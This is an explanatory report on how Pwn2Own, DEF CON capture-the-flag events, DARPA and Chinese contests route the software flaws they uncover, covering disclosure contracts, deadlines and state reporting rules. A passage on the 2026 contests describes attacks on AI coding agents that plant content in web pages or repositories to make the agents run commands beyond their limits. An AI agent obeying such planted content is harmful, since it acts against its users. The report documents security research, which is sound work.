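# How Pwn2Own, DEF CON, DARPA and Chinese hacking contests handle the flaws they uncover

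## What hacking contests produce and who can be told

In a hacking contest, people or programs try to break into computer systems for points or prize money. At Pwn2Own, which the security company Trend Micro runs through its Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), contestants attack fully updated commercial products. DEF CON, a yearly hacker convention in Las Vegas, hosts a capture-the-flag contest (CTF) in which teams attack and defend software that the organisers have deliberately made insecure. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, has twice staged contests between automated systems. China has many contests, and the Tianfu Cup in Chengdu is the closest counterpart to Pwn2Own.

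Some of these contests produce knowledge of flaws that stays dangerous until the affected product is fixed. Contest rules and national laws determine who gets that knowledge and in what order. Western commentators often describe a simple split in which Western contests inform the product's maker and Chinese contests inform the Chinese state. An invented example can introduce most of the terms needed to check that description.

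### One flaw, from discovery to the last update

Suppose a company called Clipsoft makes a program that previews e-mail attachments, and ten million office computers run it. Each attachment begins with a number giving the length of its title. The program sets aside memory for 256 characters, then copies as many characters as that number specifies without checking that they fit. This mistake is a flaw, also called a vulnerability or bug. A title of 5,000 characters spills into neighbouring memory, where the program keeps the address of the next instruction it will run. Anyone who writes the title carefully can replace that address and so decide what the computer does next.

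On 1 March a researcher notices the missing check. By 20 March she has an exploit, meaning code or a procedure that uses a flaw to make a system do what it should not. Her exploit is a document that runs a program of her choosing when someone previews it. Real exploits usually take more work, because modern systems have several layers of defence and an attacker may need a separate flaw for each. At Pwn2Own Berlin in May 2026, Orange Tsai of the Taiwanese team DEVCORE combined three flaws to take full control of Microsoft Exchange, a mail server, and won $200,000, according to TrendAI (2026), the business arm of Trend Micro.

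Until Clipsoft has a fix, the flaw is a zero-day, meaning that the vendor (the company or open-source project that makes the product) has had no days to fix it. *From Vegas to Chengdu* (Benincasa, 2024), a study of Chinese hacking for the Swiss university ETH Zurich, uses the term only for flaws unknown to both the vendor and the public. Others also use it for flaws that the vendor knows about but has not yet fixed. The wider sense suits contests better, since users remain unprotected until a fix exists, even if the vendor knows about the flaw.

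The researcher now has to decide whom to tell. Under coordinated disclosure, she writes privately to Clipsoft, say on 1 April, and keeps quiet until a fix is ready or a deadline passes. The deadline is commonly 90 days, which is also how long ZDI gives vendors after Pwn2Own, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Find 47 Zero-Days at Pwn2Own Berlin* (2026). Clipsoft confirms the flaw and obtains a number for it from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue that gives each flaw a single identifier, made up of a year and a serial number, so that everyone can refer to it the same way. A vendor can reserve the number weeks before it publishes any details.

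On 10 June Clipsoft releases a patch, a new version of the program that checks the length of the title, along with a short notice carrying the CVE number. The flaw is now an n-day, *n* being the number of days since it became public. The danger may grow for a while, because anyone can compare the old version with the new one, spot the added check and work back to the flaw. Something similar happened after the White House drew attention to flaws in Microsoft Exchange that Chinese hackers were using. DeSombre (2022), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, reported that observed attacks from China then rose sharply, and she interpreted this as a rush to break into as many computers as possible before their owners could protect them.

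By July, eight million of the ten million computers have the patch. One machine in a dentist's back office stays vulnerable for another two years because nobody restarts it. The flaw stops mattering when that machine is updated or scrapped.

From 20 March to 10 June, the researcher's document would have worked on every one of those computers. If they had learned the details on 2 April, a security company could have shielded its own customers and an intelligence agency could have read other people's mail. Someone else might also have found the same missing check independently in April. This is called rediscovery, and it makes delay risky even when the first finder keeps the secret.

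### Three kinds of contest

Exploit contests produce live zero-days. The organisers announce the targets and prizes beforehand and install all available updates, so flaws that have already been patched won't work. In an article carried by Insurance Journal, Dustin Childs of ZDI, who has worked with Pwn2Own since 2009, described the best winning hack he had seen. A member of a Chinese team typed an address into the browser of a hardened, fully updated Windows machine and took both hands off the keyboard. The code at that address then gave the team administrator rights. The yield has risen since then. Pwn2Own's main contest of 2016 brought in 21 flaws. Gibson (2026), in *TrendAI Zero Day Initiative awards over $1,2m at Pwn2Own*, counted 98 zero-days from the Irish edition of October 2026, in products that ranged from printers and phones to AI coding agents, for $1,262,000 in prizes.

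Capture-the-flag contests (CTFs) produce hacking techniques and trained people. A team proves it has broken into a system by handing over the "flag", a secret string of text hidden there. China Observers' *An Inside Look at China's Hacking Competitions* describes two main formats. In a jeopardy contest, teams solve separate puzzles, such as breaking a cipher or working out what a program does without its source code. In an attack-defence contest, each team typically runs a copy of the same insecure software and has to repair it while breaking into the other teams' copies. The organisers planted the flaws, and nobody relies on the software outside the contest, so winners can publish their full solutions soon afterwards without endangering anyone.

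The lasting product of capture-the-flag contests (CTFs) is skill. Cary and Benincasa, who analysed more than 120 contests held in China since 2004, describe CTFs as a way for universities to check that students can apply what they learned in class, and for working professionals to keep up skills that their jobs do not exercise. Some players go on to look for flaws in real products. Qidan He played in the DEF CON contest and, at 22, won at Pwn2Own with a laboratory of the Chinese internet company Tencent. A contest that involves no secret flaws can therefore still add to the supply of zero-days some years later, and rules about reporting flaws will not change that.

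Automated contests produce tools. The entrants are cyber reasoning systems, software that finds, proves and patches flaws without human help. DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge of 2016 set the pattern, and Cary's *Robot Hacking Games* traces a series of government-backed Chinese contests to its influence. Cary points out that a mature tool would let defenders patch flaws as fast as they turn up, but would also let attackers build exploits at the same speed. The format is still spreading. In August 2026 forty teams, half of them from mainland China, met in a Hong Kong final in which AI agents competed, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *Hong Kong hosts 40 teams for AI cybersecurity challenge* (2026).

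The exploit contest is the only one of these formats that always ends with somebody knowing an undisclosed flaw in a product in use, so it is the only one that must always settle whom to tell. The other formats can uncover such a flaw by accident. If a CTF organiser builds a puzzle on real software, or a DARPA entrant searches real code, a contestant may find a flaw that nobody planted. A contest that produces a tool raises a different problem, because the builders can publish, sell or keep it, and whoever has it can look for flaws that no contest covered.

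### Five questions to ask of any finding

A finding's route is the path it takes from its finder to its first recipients, its later recipients and the public. Answering five questions is enough to describe a route.

1. What does the contest produce? It may be a working exploit, a written solution, a trained person or a tool, and only some of these can hurt a stranger.
2. Whom must the finder tell first? A contract can settle this, as at Pwn2Own, where the prize buys the flaw. So can a statute.
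3. Who else sees it early? Organisers, sponsors, officials and paying customers may all come between the finder and the public. TrendAI advertises that its own customers get protection an average of three months before the rest of the industry.
4. When does the public learn? The answer may be a fixed deadline, the day of the patch, or never.
5. Who may lawfully hold it back? The US government, for instance, has a procedure called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process for deciding whether to disclose a flaw it holds or to keep it for its own use.

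Who first learns of a flaw is a weak indicator of how long ordinary users stay exposed to it. A state that learns of a flaw early need not keep it secret, and a vendor that learns first may leave it unfixed for months.

### How the contests grew apart

Dragos Ruiu, the founder of the CanSecWest security conference in Vancouver, started Pwn2Own in 2007 to show that Apple's Mac OS X was less secure than people believed. "Pwn" is hacker slang for taking control of a machine, and at first the prize was the laptop itself. According to Trend Micro's *Pwn2Own*, the organiser's own history, this changed on the first day of the conference, when ZDI (which Trend Micro acquired years later) offered a flat $10,000 for any flaw used in the contest. A year later ZDI was running the event and buying every flaw that contestants demonstrated, with the prize money as payment.

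Chinese researchers began competing at Pwn2Own in 2013, when Shanghai's Keen Team broke into an iPhone at the mobile edition in Tokyo. Benincasa added up what Chinese teams won at the main Vancouver contest in the years that followed.

| Year | Won by Chinese teams | Total paid out | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $115,000 | $850,000 | 13% |
| 2015 | $235,000 | $557,000 | 42% |
| 2016 | $315,000 | $460,000 | 68% |
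| 2017 | $665,000 | $833,000 | 79% |

In 2016 ZDI created the title "Master of Pwn" for the overall winner, and Chinese teams won it at all four contests of 2016 and 2017. ZDI received all the flaws they used to win and passed them on to the vendors, most of which were American.

Zhou Hongyi, head of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, objected to this in September 2017, arguing that knowledge of undisclosed flaws "should remain in China". Qihoo 360 employees had won the Vancouver contest that spring. A representative of Chaitin, a Beijing security company that had also competed, said in South China Morning Post's *China discourages its hackers from foreign competitions so they don't help others* that the government told the company at the end of the year to stay away from foreign contests. No Chinese team came to Vancouver in March 2018.

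It is unclear how formal the ban was. Trend Micro's e-mail to the newspaper said the rules "no longer encourage" taking part, while its contest director said "no longer allow" in CyberScoop's *China’s government is keeping its security researchers from attending conferences*. Adam Segal, a specialist in Chinese cyber policy, told CyberScoop that researchers could no longer attend or report flaws to third parties but could still report or sell them to vendors. If Segal was right, the ban cut off reports to ZDI, a middleman between researchers and vendors.

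The Tianfu Cup opened in Chengdu that November, with much the same Western targets. In September 2021 China introduced rules on reporting flaws that apply both inside and outside contests. DARPA returned to hacking contests with its AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025. The Tianfu Cup lapsed in 2024 and 2025 and came back on 29 and 30 January 2026 under the Ministry of Public Security, China's police ministry, with no public results, according to VPN Central's *China Relaunches Tianfu Cup Hacking Contest with Government Control and Secrecy* (2026).

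### The claim about East and West

Winnona DeSombre, then a research fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, gave the usual view in testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in February 2022. She said that equivalent contests elsewhere commonly report flaws directly to the companies affected, whereas flaws from Chinese contests are "given to the Chinese government before companies even hear about them". The commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) went further, stating that China's reporting policy, contests and agreements with universities together give the security services a steady stream of flaws for state-sponsored operations.

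DeSombre's sentence is about the order of events, which a reader can check against rules and dates. The commissioners' version is about how the flaws are used, which needs different evidence, such as an attack in which somebody recognises a flaw from a contest. A ministry might collect every report and do nothing with most of them, so proving the first claim would not prove the second.

Benincasa (2024), in *From World Champions to State Assets*, explains why a state would want such an arrangement. Finding zero-days is slow and expensive, and a buyer on the private market can rarely tell a reliable exploit from a bad one. A reporting duty gives the state the work of some of the world's best researchers for free. He also raises a difficulty for his own side. Western vendors still receive many reports from Chinese researchers, but Chinese state hackers still break into those vendors' products.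 He leaves open whether slow patching, careless victims or flaws that work only in combination explain this.

The Western half of the claim also has a weakness. In an article carried by Insurance Journal, Childs said that the National Security Agency (NSA), America's signals intelligence service, does not force ZDI to disclose anything to it. Greg Austin, who has advised governments on China's cyber policy, pointed out in the same article that the NSA and the CIA keep flaws they have discovered so they can attack other countries' systems, and added, "China's the same." Both men can be right, because American agencies may stockpile flaws they find themselves without forcing a contest organiser to disclose any.

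China's 2018 regulation, as translated in CSET's *Notice on Regulating the Promotion of Cybersecurity Competitions* (2018), requires contestants to promptly report dangerous flaws to the police and other departments, and says they should also notify the product's provider. The article has contestants reporting to the government "first", but the translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, does not use that word or specify an order. China's foreign ministry told the reporters that the country's reporting regulations explicitly support giving flaw information directly to vendors, including foreign ones. That does not contradict DeSombre's statement, since a vendor could receive the information a day or a year after the police.

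## Pwn2Own: from a live exploit to a vendor's patch

Pwn2Own is the best evidence for the claim about Western contests, because its rules require the organiser to tell the vendor about every winning flaw. But the vendor hears second, after Trend Micro, which sells protection against such attacks.

On 14 May 2026, the opening day of Pwn2Own Berlin, Orange Tsai of DEVCORE combined four flaws to escape the sandbox of Microsoft's Edge browser and won $175,000, according to Security Point Break's *Pwn2Own Finds an AI Problem of Its Own* (2026). The sandbox isolates code from web pages so that a malicious page can't reach the rest of the computer.

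### Registration

Zero Day Initiative's rules for Berlin required contestants to be adults, attend in person and open a ZDI researcher account. To register, they had to complete a questionnaire and a separate form for each target by 7 May. The rules excluded Trend Micro staff and residents of countries under US embargo or sanctions. ZDI's *FAQs* list Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria as the countries whose residents it cannot accept. Mainland China is not among them, so the main obstacle for Chinese researchers is the pressure that their own government began to apply in 2017.

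Before registration closes, ZDI staff also e-mail each contestant to ask how the exploit will show that it has worked and whether it needs anything that would disqualify it. An attack that starts from an administrator's account and takes four reboots is unlikely to qualify, according to *What to Expect when Exploiting* (Childs, 2022). ZDI therefore learns roughly what kind of attack is coming, but a contestant who attends in person can withhold the exploit and its documentation until the contest begins.

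### Thirty minutes on stage

A random draw sets the order of attempts. Each contestant gets three ten-minute tries within half an hour, not counting the time to set up the device. The target is fully updated and runs in its default configuration. The contestant starts the exploit with a single command and may not touch it again until it is time to show that it worked.

The flaws must be new to both the vendor and ZDI. Vendors sometimes release patches just before the contest to spoil the entries, so Childs advised contestants to check the installed versions on arrival.

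The draw affects the money too, because only the first success against a target earns the full prize. ZDI may also pay less if an entry relies on a flaw that it or the vendor already knows about, which contestants call a bug collision. In Ireland in October 2026, the Japanese company Ikotas Labs took over a Samsung Galaxy S26 by sending it one e-mail. The company received $11,000 for an attack that ZDI had listed at $50,000. Cybernews' *Hackers crack Samsung Galaxy S26 with single email in zero-day attack* (2026) reports that Samsung already knew about one of the four flaws used.

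After a successful attempt, the contestant must immediately give ZDI the working exploit, a recording of the network traffic and a white paper. The white paper must list every flaw in the chain, the order in which the exploit uses them, the affected versions and the faulty lines of code with the contestant's comments. ZDI disqualifies entries without a white paper. Its staff compare white papers to judge whether two contestants used the same flaw, and the vendor's engineers later use them to find the code that needs fixing. Trend Micro's history of the contest describes this stage as a chance for vendors and researchers to discuss flaws directly, "in real time". A vendor with staff at the contest may therefore learn the essentials within hours.

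### What the winner signs over

The exploit and white paper become Trend Micro's property under a separate contract, the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI) *Researcher Agreement* (2017). A researcher who accepts payment transfers all rights in the flaw information, may not release it to any third party, and may not make "any use whatsoever" of it. Once ZDI or the vendor has published an advisory (a short public notice about the flaw), the researcher may republish that notice but needs written permission to change it in any way. Under these terms, Orange Tsai would need Trend Micro's agreement to give a talk explaining the Edge attack in more detail than the advisory.

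Trend Micro accepts far fewer limits. The contract gives it full ownership of the flaws it buys, free of the confidentiality duties that bind it while it evaluates a report. The limit on resale comes from its own published policy. In the *FAQs*, ZDI promises never to resell flaws or use them offensively. Breaking that promise would probably lose ZDI the trust of the researchers and vendors it depends on, and that risk may be a stronger safeguard than any contract clause. Still, the company can change the policy.

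While ZDI is evaluating a report, the agreement lets Trend Micro disclose it if a court or a "governmental investigative body" compels it to. After buying the report, the company needs no such exception. Childs has said that the NSA does not force ZDI to disclose anything, but the contract would not prevent that practice from changing.

Contestants hand over only the flaws used in a winning entry, and the contest rules don't cover any others they may have found. Several teams told a Trend Micro researcher that they had found many exploits for one Nvidia program, although they needed only one to win, according to Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026). Satoki Tsuji, the head of Ikotas Labs, said before the Irish contest that he had several ways into each of two phones and planned to report them all to the vendors. Ikotas Labs also advertised its entry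 as proof that a Japanese firm could supply phone-hacking techniques for criminal investigations, Cybernews reported.

The rules require contestants to hand over their findings only after a successful demonstration. Berlin had eight failures, according to SecurityWeek's *Hackers Earn $1.3 Million at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026), and more withdrawals than the organisers had expected. A failure may mean only that a working exploit didn't finish in time.

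### Who pays

Trend Micro pays the prize money, so Microsoft did not have to pay for the Edge chain. Winners receive their money within eight weeks of meeting all the requirements, so by 9 July for an entry completed on 14 May. Vendors can also sponsor the contest. TrendAI said that Nvidia sponsored the Berlin contest for the first time and brought its own category of targets.

Outside the contest, ZDI buys flaws all year. According to Zero Day Initiative's *How It Works*, a researcher submits a report, ZDI's staff reproduce the attack and make an offer, and the researcher still owns the report if the two sides don't agree on a price. At Pwn2Own, ZDI publishes the price in advance and the test takes place in front of an audience. ZDI then treats the flaw like any other purchase.

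### Ninety days or 120

Most press coverage reports that vendors have 90 days to fix the flaws that contestants demonstrate. Infosecurity Magazine gave that figure for Berlin, and its *Pwn2Own Hackers Find 32 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities on Day One* (2026) repeated it for Ireland. The rules for the two contests contain no deadline and state only that ZDI will disclose the flaws to the affected vendors.

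The Zero Day Initiative (ZDI) *Disclosure Policy* sets a standard period of 120 days and allows extensions only in rare circumstances. According to the *FAQs*, patches and advisories for contest flaws follow the "same lifecycle" as ordinary submissions, which would make the contest deadline 120 days too. The written policy mentions 90 days only as one of three shorter periods for faulty patches. The journalists who report a 90-day contest deadline may be passing on something that ZDI tells vendors at the event, or repeating last year's story.

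For the Edge entry, assuming that ZDI told Microsoft on the day of the demonstration, the dates work out as follows.

| Date in 2026 | Days since the demonstration | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 14 May | 0 | DEVCORE hands over the exploit; ZDI notifies Microsoft; Trend Micro may send protective filters to its customers |
| 12 August | 90 | Deadline as the press reports it |
| 11 September | 120 | Deadline under ZDI's general policy |

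Vendors that don't answer get much less time. ZDI writes again after five business days, and after another five it may ask an intermediary, such as a national computer emergency team, to make contact. Fifteen business days after the first message, it may publish. If ZDI first contacted a vendor on 14 May, it could have published from 4 June, ignoring public holidays.

If a vendor responds but misses the deadline, ZDI publishes a limited advisory that describes ways to reduce the risk but gives few technical details. ZDI promises not to keep a flaw secret just because the vendor doesn't want to fix it, and plans to publish a summary of its correspondence with the vendor. In the meantime, it keeps a public list of upcoming advisories with each vendor's name and the date ZDI notified it, so outsiders can see that an unfixed flaw exists without learning where it is.

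ZDI has a separate disclosure timetable for flaws whose patches don't work. Gorenc (2022) wrote in *New Disclosure Timelines for Bugs Resulting from Incomplete Patches* that ZDI staff had noticed patches getting worse and vendors saying less about them. A vendor whose patch fails now gets 30 days if the flaw is critical and attackers are using it or about to. It gets 60 days if the flaw is critical or high-severity, the old patch gives some protection and no attack looks imminent, and 90 days in all other cases.

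These periods start with the new report, so the deadline can fall long after the demonstration. If Microsoft had released an incomplete patch on 12 August and ZDI had reported the problem on 20 August, the new deadline would have been 19 September, 19 October or 18 November, depending on severity. The last date is 188 days after the demonstration. Real attackers have exploited an incomplete patch, getting round Microsoft's first fix for a SharePoint flaw from the 2025 Berlin contest.

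ZDI cut its deadline from 180 days to 120 after studying its own patch records. Gorenc said the change helped reduce the overall time vendors took to patch flaws. He published no figures with the claim, and vendors may have been speeding up for other reasons too.

### How many flaws vendors fix in time

There seems to be no published count of how many of the 47 Berlin flaws had a patch by 12 August or by 11 September. ZDI's list of upcoming advisories could be used for a rough count because it includes notification dates, though it mixes contest flaws with ordinary submissions. It is too early to count patches for the Irish contest, since the 90th day after its opening is 4 January 2027 and the 120th is 3 February.

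The best available clue to how long a patch or advisory takes is a marketing figure. Gibson reported that in October 2026 TrendAI said its customers get protection an average of 115 days before the rest of the industry; in May the company had said three months. If filters go out when ZDI notifies the vendor, and everyone else has to wait for the patch or the advisory, then the average wait is about 115 days. That is well over the 90 days in the press reports and just under the 120 in the policy.

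The estimate is crude because it covers all of ZDI's purchases, a few very late patches could pull the average up, and a company has reason to make its head start look long. Still, it suggests that many vendors use most of the time they get and that a fair number probably take more than 90 days. TrendAI complains that vendors increasingly neglect to patch flaws reported by researchers.

Some flaws shown at the contest have gone from exploit to patch. Two from Pwn2Own Berlin in 2025, in the Redis database and Nvidia's Container Toolkit, have public CVE numbers and ZDI advisories.

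### Who gets protection first

Trend Micro pays for flaws in other companies' products so that it can write filters for its own customers. Its staff study the exploit and write a rule that recognises the attack, for example in network traffic, and blocks it. The company calls this virtual patching, and it leaves the faulty program unchanged. The *Disclosure Policy* allows these filters to go to customers at the same time as ZDI notifies the vendor.

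Trend Micro gives its customers early protection without telling them what the flaw is. They get a filter with a vague description, encrypted so that nobody can work back from the rule to the flaw. Trend Micro updates the description after the vendor publishes a fix. Its customers include governments, which get the filter on the same terms as any other buyer, without the details they would need to build an attack.

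Rachel Jin, the head of TrendAI, made the commercial case for the contest after Berlin, saying that it helps vendors patch and lets the company offer protection "well ahead of the rest of the industry". In October, Childs said the company also uses the exploits that contestants demonstrate to train its own research capability to find and fix flaws faster, Gibson reported.

A hospital that subscribes is protected against the Edge attack from May, while a clinic that doesn't has to wait for Microsoft's patch. ZDI argues that secrecy protects the clinic too, since attackers can't use a flaw that nobody has published. This holds as long as nobody else finds the flaw, but the contest shows that others do. According to Trend Micro, two of the four teams that attacked the coding program Claude Code in Berlin used flaws that duplicated earlier finds in the same contest.

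Trend Micro also has a conflict of interest. It sets the deadline for vendors, and the longer a vendor takes, the longer Trend Micro's customers have something that their competitors lack. In its favour, Trend Micro shortened its own advantage by cutting the limit from 180 days to 120. A critic could still fairly ask why the limit isn't 90 days, which much of the press believes it already is.

None of this leaves the clinic worse off than if there had been no contest. The flaw was in Edge before DEVCORE found it, and without a buyer the team might have kept it or sold it to somebody who would never have told Microsoft. The subscriber gains more, but the clinic gets a patch it might otherwise have gone without.

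### The two contests of 2026

ZDI paid out slightly less in Ireland than in Berlin and received twice as many flaws.

| Contest | Unique zero-days | Prize money | Average per zero-day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin, May 2025 | 28 | $1,078,750 | $38,527 |
| Berlin, May 2026 | 47 | $1,298,250 | $27,622 |
| Ireland, October 2026 | 98 | $1,262,000 | $12,878 |

The 2025 figures come from Zero Day Initiative's *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026* (2026). The fall in the average does not prove that flaws are getting cheaper, because the contests had different targets. Ireland's included printers and a blood-pressure monitor, while Berlin's included Microsoft Exchange. The change between the two Berlin contests is harder to explain by a difference in targets, though the 2026 contest added cheaper AI targets.

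In Berlin, DEVCORE won $505,000 of the total. In Ireland, 51 of 63 attempts succeeded, according to Dotekomanie's *Hackeři prolomili Pixel 10 a odnesli si přes 560 tisíc dolarů* (2026). All seven attempts against the Galaxy S26 succeeded, as did three of four against Google's Pixel 10. Ikotas Labs won the full listed prize of $300,000 for its Pixel attack, which also earned it the overall title.

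Both contests included AI coding agents, which use a language model to read and edit a user's code and run commands on the user's machine. To win, a contestant had to plant something in material the agent would normally handle, such as a web page or a code repository, and use it to run commands outside the agent's intended limits. Talking the model into misbehaving did not count. OpenNET's *На соревновании Pwn2Own в Берлине продемонстрированы взломы RHEL, Windows 11 и AI-агентов* (2026) lists four successful attacks on OpenAI's Codex, three on Anthropic's Claude Code and two on Cursor, which earned $195,000 in total, about 15% of the Berlin prize money.

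The Trend Micro researcher who sat in on some of the Berlin disclosures traced the problems in all three agents to similar causes. The agents rely on older developer tools that can do more than is safe when a model is using them, and they ask users to accept risks they may be unable to judge. In Berlin, an entry could win with a flaw in a tool the agent depends on, but ZDI narrowed the category for Ireland by requiring a separate flaw in the agent itself. Ikotas Labs still broke into Codex on the first day with a single flaw that let it insert extra options into a command.

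### When Berlin ran out of slots

In May 2026, for the first time in Pwn2Own's 19 years, ZDI turned away researchers with working exploits, Security Point Break reported. Close to 100 entries arrived in the last 72 hours before registration closed. Live attempts in front of judges take time, and the three-day schedule could not fit them all. The opening day had room for 22, according to *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026).

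Childs blamed the surge on AI tools, which researchers were using both to find flaws and to write the documents required for registration. Submissions to ZDI as a whole had risen 450% in a year. The answers of the contestants whom the Trend Micro researcher questioned partly support Childs's explanation. All had used language models at some stage, nearly all for the white paper and many for the first search for flaws, where they reported a lot of false alarms.

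ZDI had announced 7 May as the registration deadline from the start, although some reports, including Hackread's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Hits Capacity as Rejected Hackers Release 0-Days* (2026), described it as an early closure. The problem was that the rules set no limit on the number of entries, so ZDI had to choose among them afterwards.

A researcher whose entry is rejected has sold nothing and can do anything lawful with the flaw. One of them, who goes by ggwhyp, reported a complete attack on the Firefox browser to its maker, Mozilla, which fixed the flaws in a version released the week of the contest. Childs confirmed that the fix also broke other Firefox entries that ZDI had accepted. Those contestants lost their chance at a prize, but Firefox users got a patch within days, when it could have taken months through the contest.

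A group called xchglabs reportedly had 86 flaws ready in AI and infrastructure software and began sending them to the vendors. One tally put the number of rejected researchers above 150, but Security Point Break could not verify it. SecurityWeek relayed a report that some of them had begun to publish their exploits, which would leave users exposed with no patch and no filter. It is unclear how much usable attack code came out, and the documented damage is smaller than the announcements suggested. In the Firefox case, videos of the attack circulated, but Mozilla said that it knew of no attacks and that, to its knowledge, nobody had released the code.

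ZDI urged those it had turned away to go to the vendors or to its ordinary buying programme, which has no limit on submissions. That programme was also under strain. Childs said ZDI had begun using AI agents to sort reports and weed out poor ones, so that an analyst looks at 20 cases instead of 1,000.

### What ZDI changed for Ireland

In July, Childs (2026) announced new entry conditions in *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026*, citing overcrowding in Berlin. These conditions are the main difference between the Zero Day Initiative's rules for the October contest and its rules for Berlin.

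| | Berlin, May 2026 | Ireland, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total registrations | No limit | 80 |
| Entries per contestant | One per target | One per target, five in all |
| Past earnings from ZDI | No requirement | At least $15,000, with up to ten exceptions |
| Registration closes | 7 May | 1 October, or at the 80th registration |
| Winning exploits | Trend Micro owns them; vendors hear of the flaws | The same |

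A cap that ZDI publishes in advance is fairer than a selection after the event, because researchers know to register early and can take a flaw elsewhere if they are too late. The earnings test is harder to defend on disclosure grounds because it favours people who already deal with ZDI, and they are the most likely to sell to it anyway. A newcomer with an excellent exploit has to win one of ten discretionary places or first earn $15,000 through the ordinary programme.

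The cap turned out not to matter, as Ireland drew a little over 60 entries, according to Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026* (2026). People may have stayed away because of the earnings test, the shorter list of AI targets (seven, against 13 in Berlin) or the memory of being turned down in May. Tsuji, who got a place in Berlin, predicted before that contest that rejected hackers would start "revenge vulnerability disclosures". Five months after Berlin, he competed in Cork under the new rules and won.

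## DEF CON and capture-the-flag events: publishing the solutions

Orange Tsai needs Trend Micro's permission to explain the Edge attack in any detail, but a student who solves a puzzle at a capture-the-flag (CTF) contest can post her whole method, including the code, as soon as the contest closes.

### A sticker shop with a planted flaw

Suppose one puzzle is a small program called Sticker Shop, which players reach over the internet. It gives each player 10 coins. A sticker costs 10 coins and the flag, a secret line of text, costs 1,000. When a player orders something, the program multiplies the price by the quantity, checks that the player can afford the total and subtracts it from the balance. The organisers have deliberately left out a check that the quantity is above zero.

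A player orders −100 stickers. The total is −1,000 coins, less than the 10 she has, so the order goes through. Subtracting −1,000 from 10 leaves her with 1,010 coins. She buys the flag, the program prints flag{no_refunds}, and she pastes that text into the contest website for points. In a jeopardy contest, she then moves on to the next puzzle.

In an attack-defence contest, every team would run its own copy of Sticker Shop, and the organisers would put a new flag in each copy every few minutes. The first team to notice the missing check would add it to its own shop, then order −100 stickers from all the others, collecting their flags each round until they made the same repair. According to Order of the Overflow (2019), which ran the 2019 DEF CON final, a team earned one attack point for each flag it stole and one defence point for each of its own programs that held out in a round when attacks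 succeeded elsewhere.

An attack in this format doesn't stay secret for long. The order for −100 stickers crosses the network, so a victim who can see the recorded traffic can copy the attack and work out how to fix the flaw. In 2019 the organisers gave players the traffic for a program after several teams had broken into it. According to Georgia Tech, which had nine people on the winning team, teams at the 2026 final could win back part of the points for a stolen flag by finding it in recorded traffic.

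After the contest, players publish write-ups, which explain how they solved a puzzle and often include the code. CloudLabs UFSCar's *DEF CON Quals 2026* (2026) is an example from a Brazilian university group whose joint team came 28th of 686 in the online qualifier. It covers a puzzle in which the organisers handed out photographs of paper strips covered in network data, as if pigeons had carried it. The strip with the administrator's login cookie was missing. The cookie had eight characters with 16 possible values each, which gives about 4.3 billion combinations.

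One player noticed that the packet's checksum, a number computed from all its contents, had survived on another strip. Only 34,800 candidates for the missing characters agreed with it, and a script making 50 attempts a second can try them all in under 12 minutes. CloudLabs UFSCar published the script and said that none of the candidates worked when its author tried again after the contest, perhaps because the login had expired.

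CloudLabs UFSCar failed to solve another puzzle, about a radio signal, during the qualifier. The team found the missing idea in a rival team's public solution, then wrote and published its own version, including the flag.

### Who there is to tell

The organisers of Sticker Shop knew about the flaw before any player did, and no customer needs a patch. The only reason for secrecy is that an early solution would spoil the game. OWASP's *The Fine Print*, the rules of a contest at DEF CON in August 2026, prohibits players from publishing full solutions or patches for others to copy "during the event".

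Some contests use real software. *Capture the (red) flag* (Cary and Benincasa, 2024) notes that CTFs with a flaw-hunting round typically use n-days, which are flaws the vendor already knows about. A good write-up can still help someone attack a machine that has missed the update. DEF CON's 2026 final had teams defend the 1994 browser Netscape Navigator, which has few users and no longer has a vendor to notify. If a player finds a new flaw in current software, the custom of publishing everything becomes dangerous, and the player should tell the vendor first.

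### A custom with few written rules

DEF CON's capture-the-flag organisers have released game data as well as solutions. In *2016 DEF CON CTF Final Scores* (2016), LegitBS promised to release the complete game database, the source code of the engine and challenges, and the recorded network traffic. Order of the Overflow, which later took over the contest, wrote in 2019 that "all event data is being released" so that anyone could recalculate the scores. It also began publishing its own reference exploits.

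For the following year's final, Order of the Overflow (2020) released the database and traffic but removed data about programs it had not yet made public. Nautilus Institute, the next organiser, published the source code of every challenge used in the 2022 final but left out the systems needed to host them. Nobody seems to have required these releases, and each group decided for itself how much to publish. The Benevolent Bureau of Birds, which replaced Nautilus Institute in 2026, can also choose what to release.

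ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lists the later release of challenges among the topics for organisers to consider when they design an event, which also suggests that release is optional. The closest thing to a duty is in the password-cracking contest at DEF CON 2026, where the organiser, KoreLogic (2026), expects professional teams, but not casual ones, to share their techniques afterwards.

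Publishing solutions can still be a strong custom without a rule requiring it. In its bid to run the contest, Order of the Overflow wrote, "Where DEF CON CTF leads, CTF follows." pwn.college's *CTF Archive* keeps past puzzles from many contests in playable form, some from as early as 2011. But Order of the Overflow (2021) stopped hosting some of its files because heavy downloading had run up its storage bills, and directed readers to DEF CON's own media server.

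### Chinese contests publish too

Cary and Benincasa counted 54 annual hacking contests in China, of which 51 are CTFs, two are exploit contests and one combines the two. Their online tracker lists each contest's government sponsors and links to participants' write-ups. The sponsors include the ministries of education, of industry and information technology, of public security (the police) and of state security (the main civilian intelligence service), as well as the Cyberspace Administration, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the army. Many contests have several sponsors, and companies or universities organise many of them.

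Despite those sponsors, participants have posted write-ups for nearly all the contests. The claim that Chinese contests inform the state first therefore hardly applies here. The government's 2018 notice requires contestants to report dangerous flaws to the police, but they would find nothing to report in Sticker Shop.

The Chinese state uses CTFs to find skilled people. Semi-finalists in the Information Security Ironman Triathlon, which the Ministry of State Security's 13th Bureau founded with the Ministry of Education, go into a national talent database. The police ministry uses its Wangding Cup, which has drawn more than 35,000 participants in a year, to find recruits for a talent programme. Cary and Benincasa warn that their attendance figures count people once for each year they take part.

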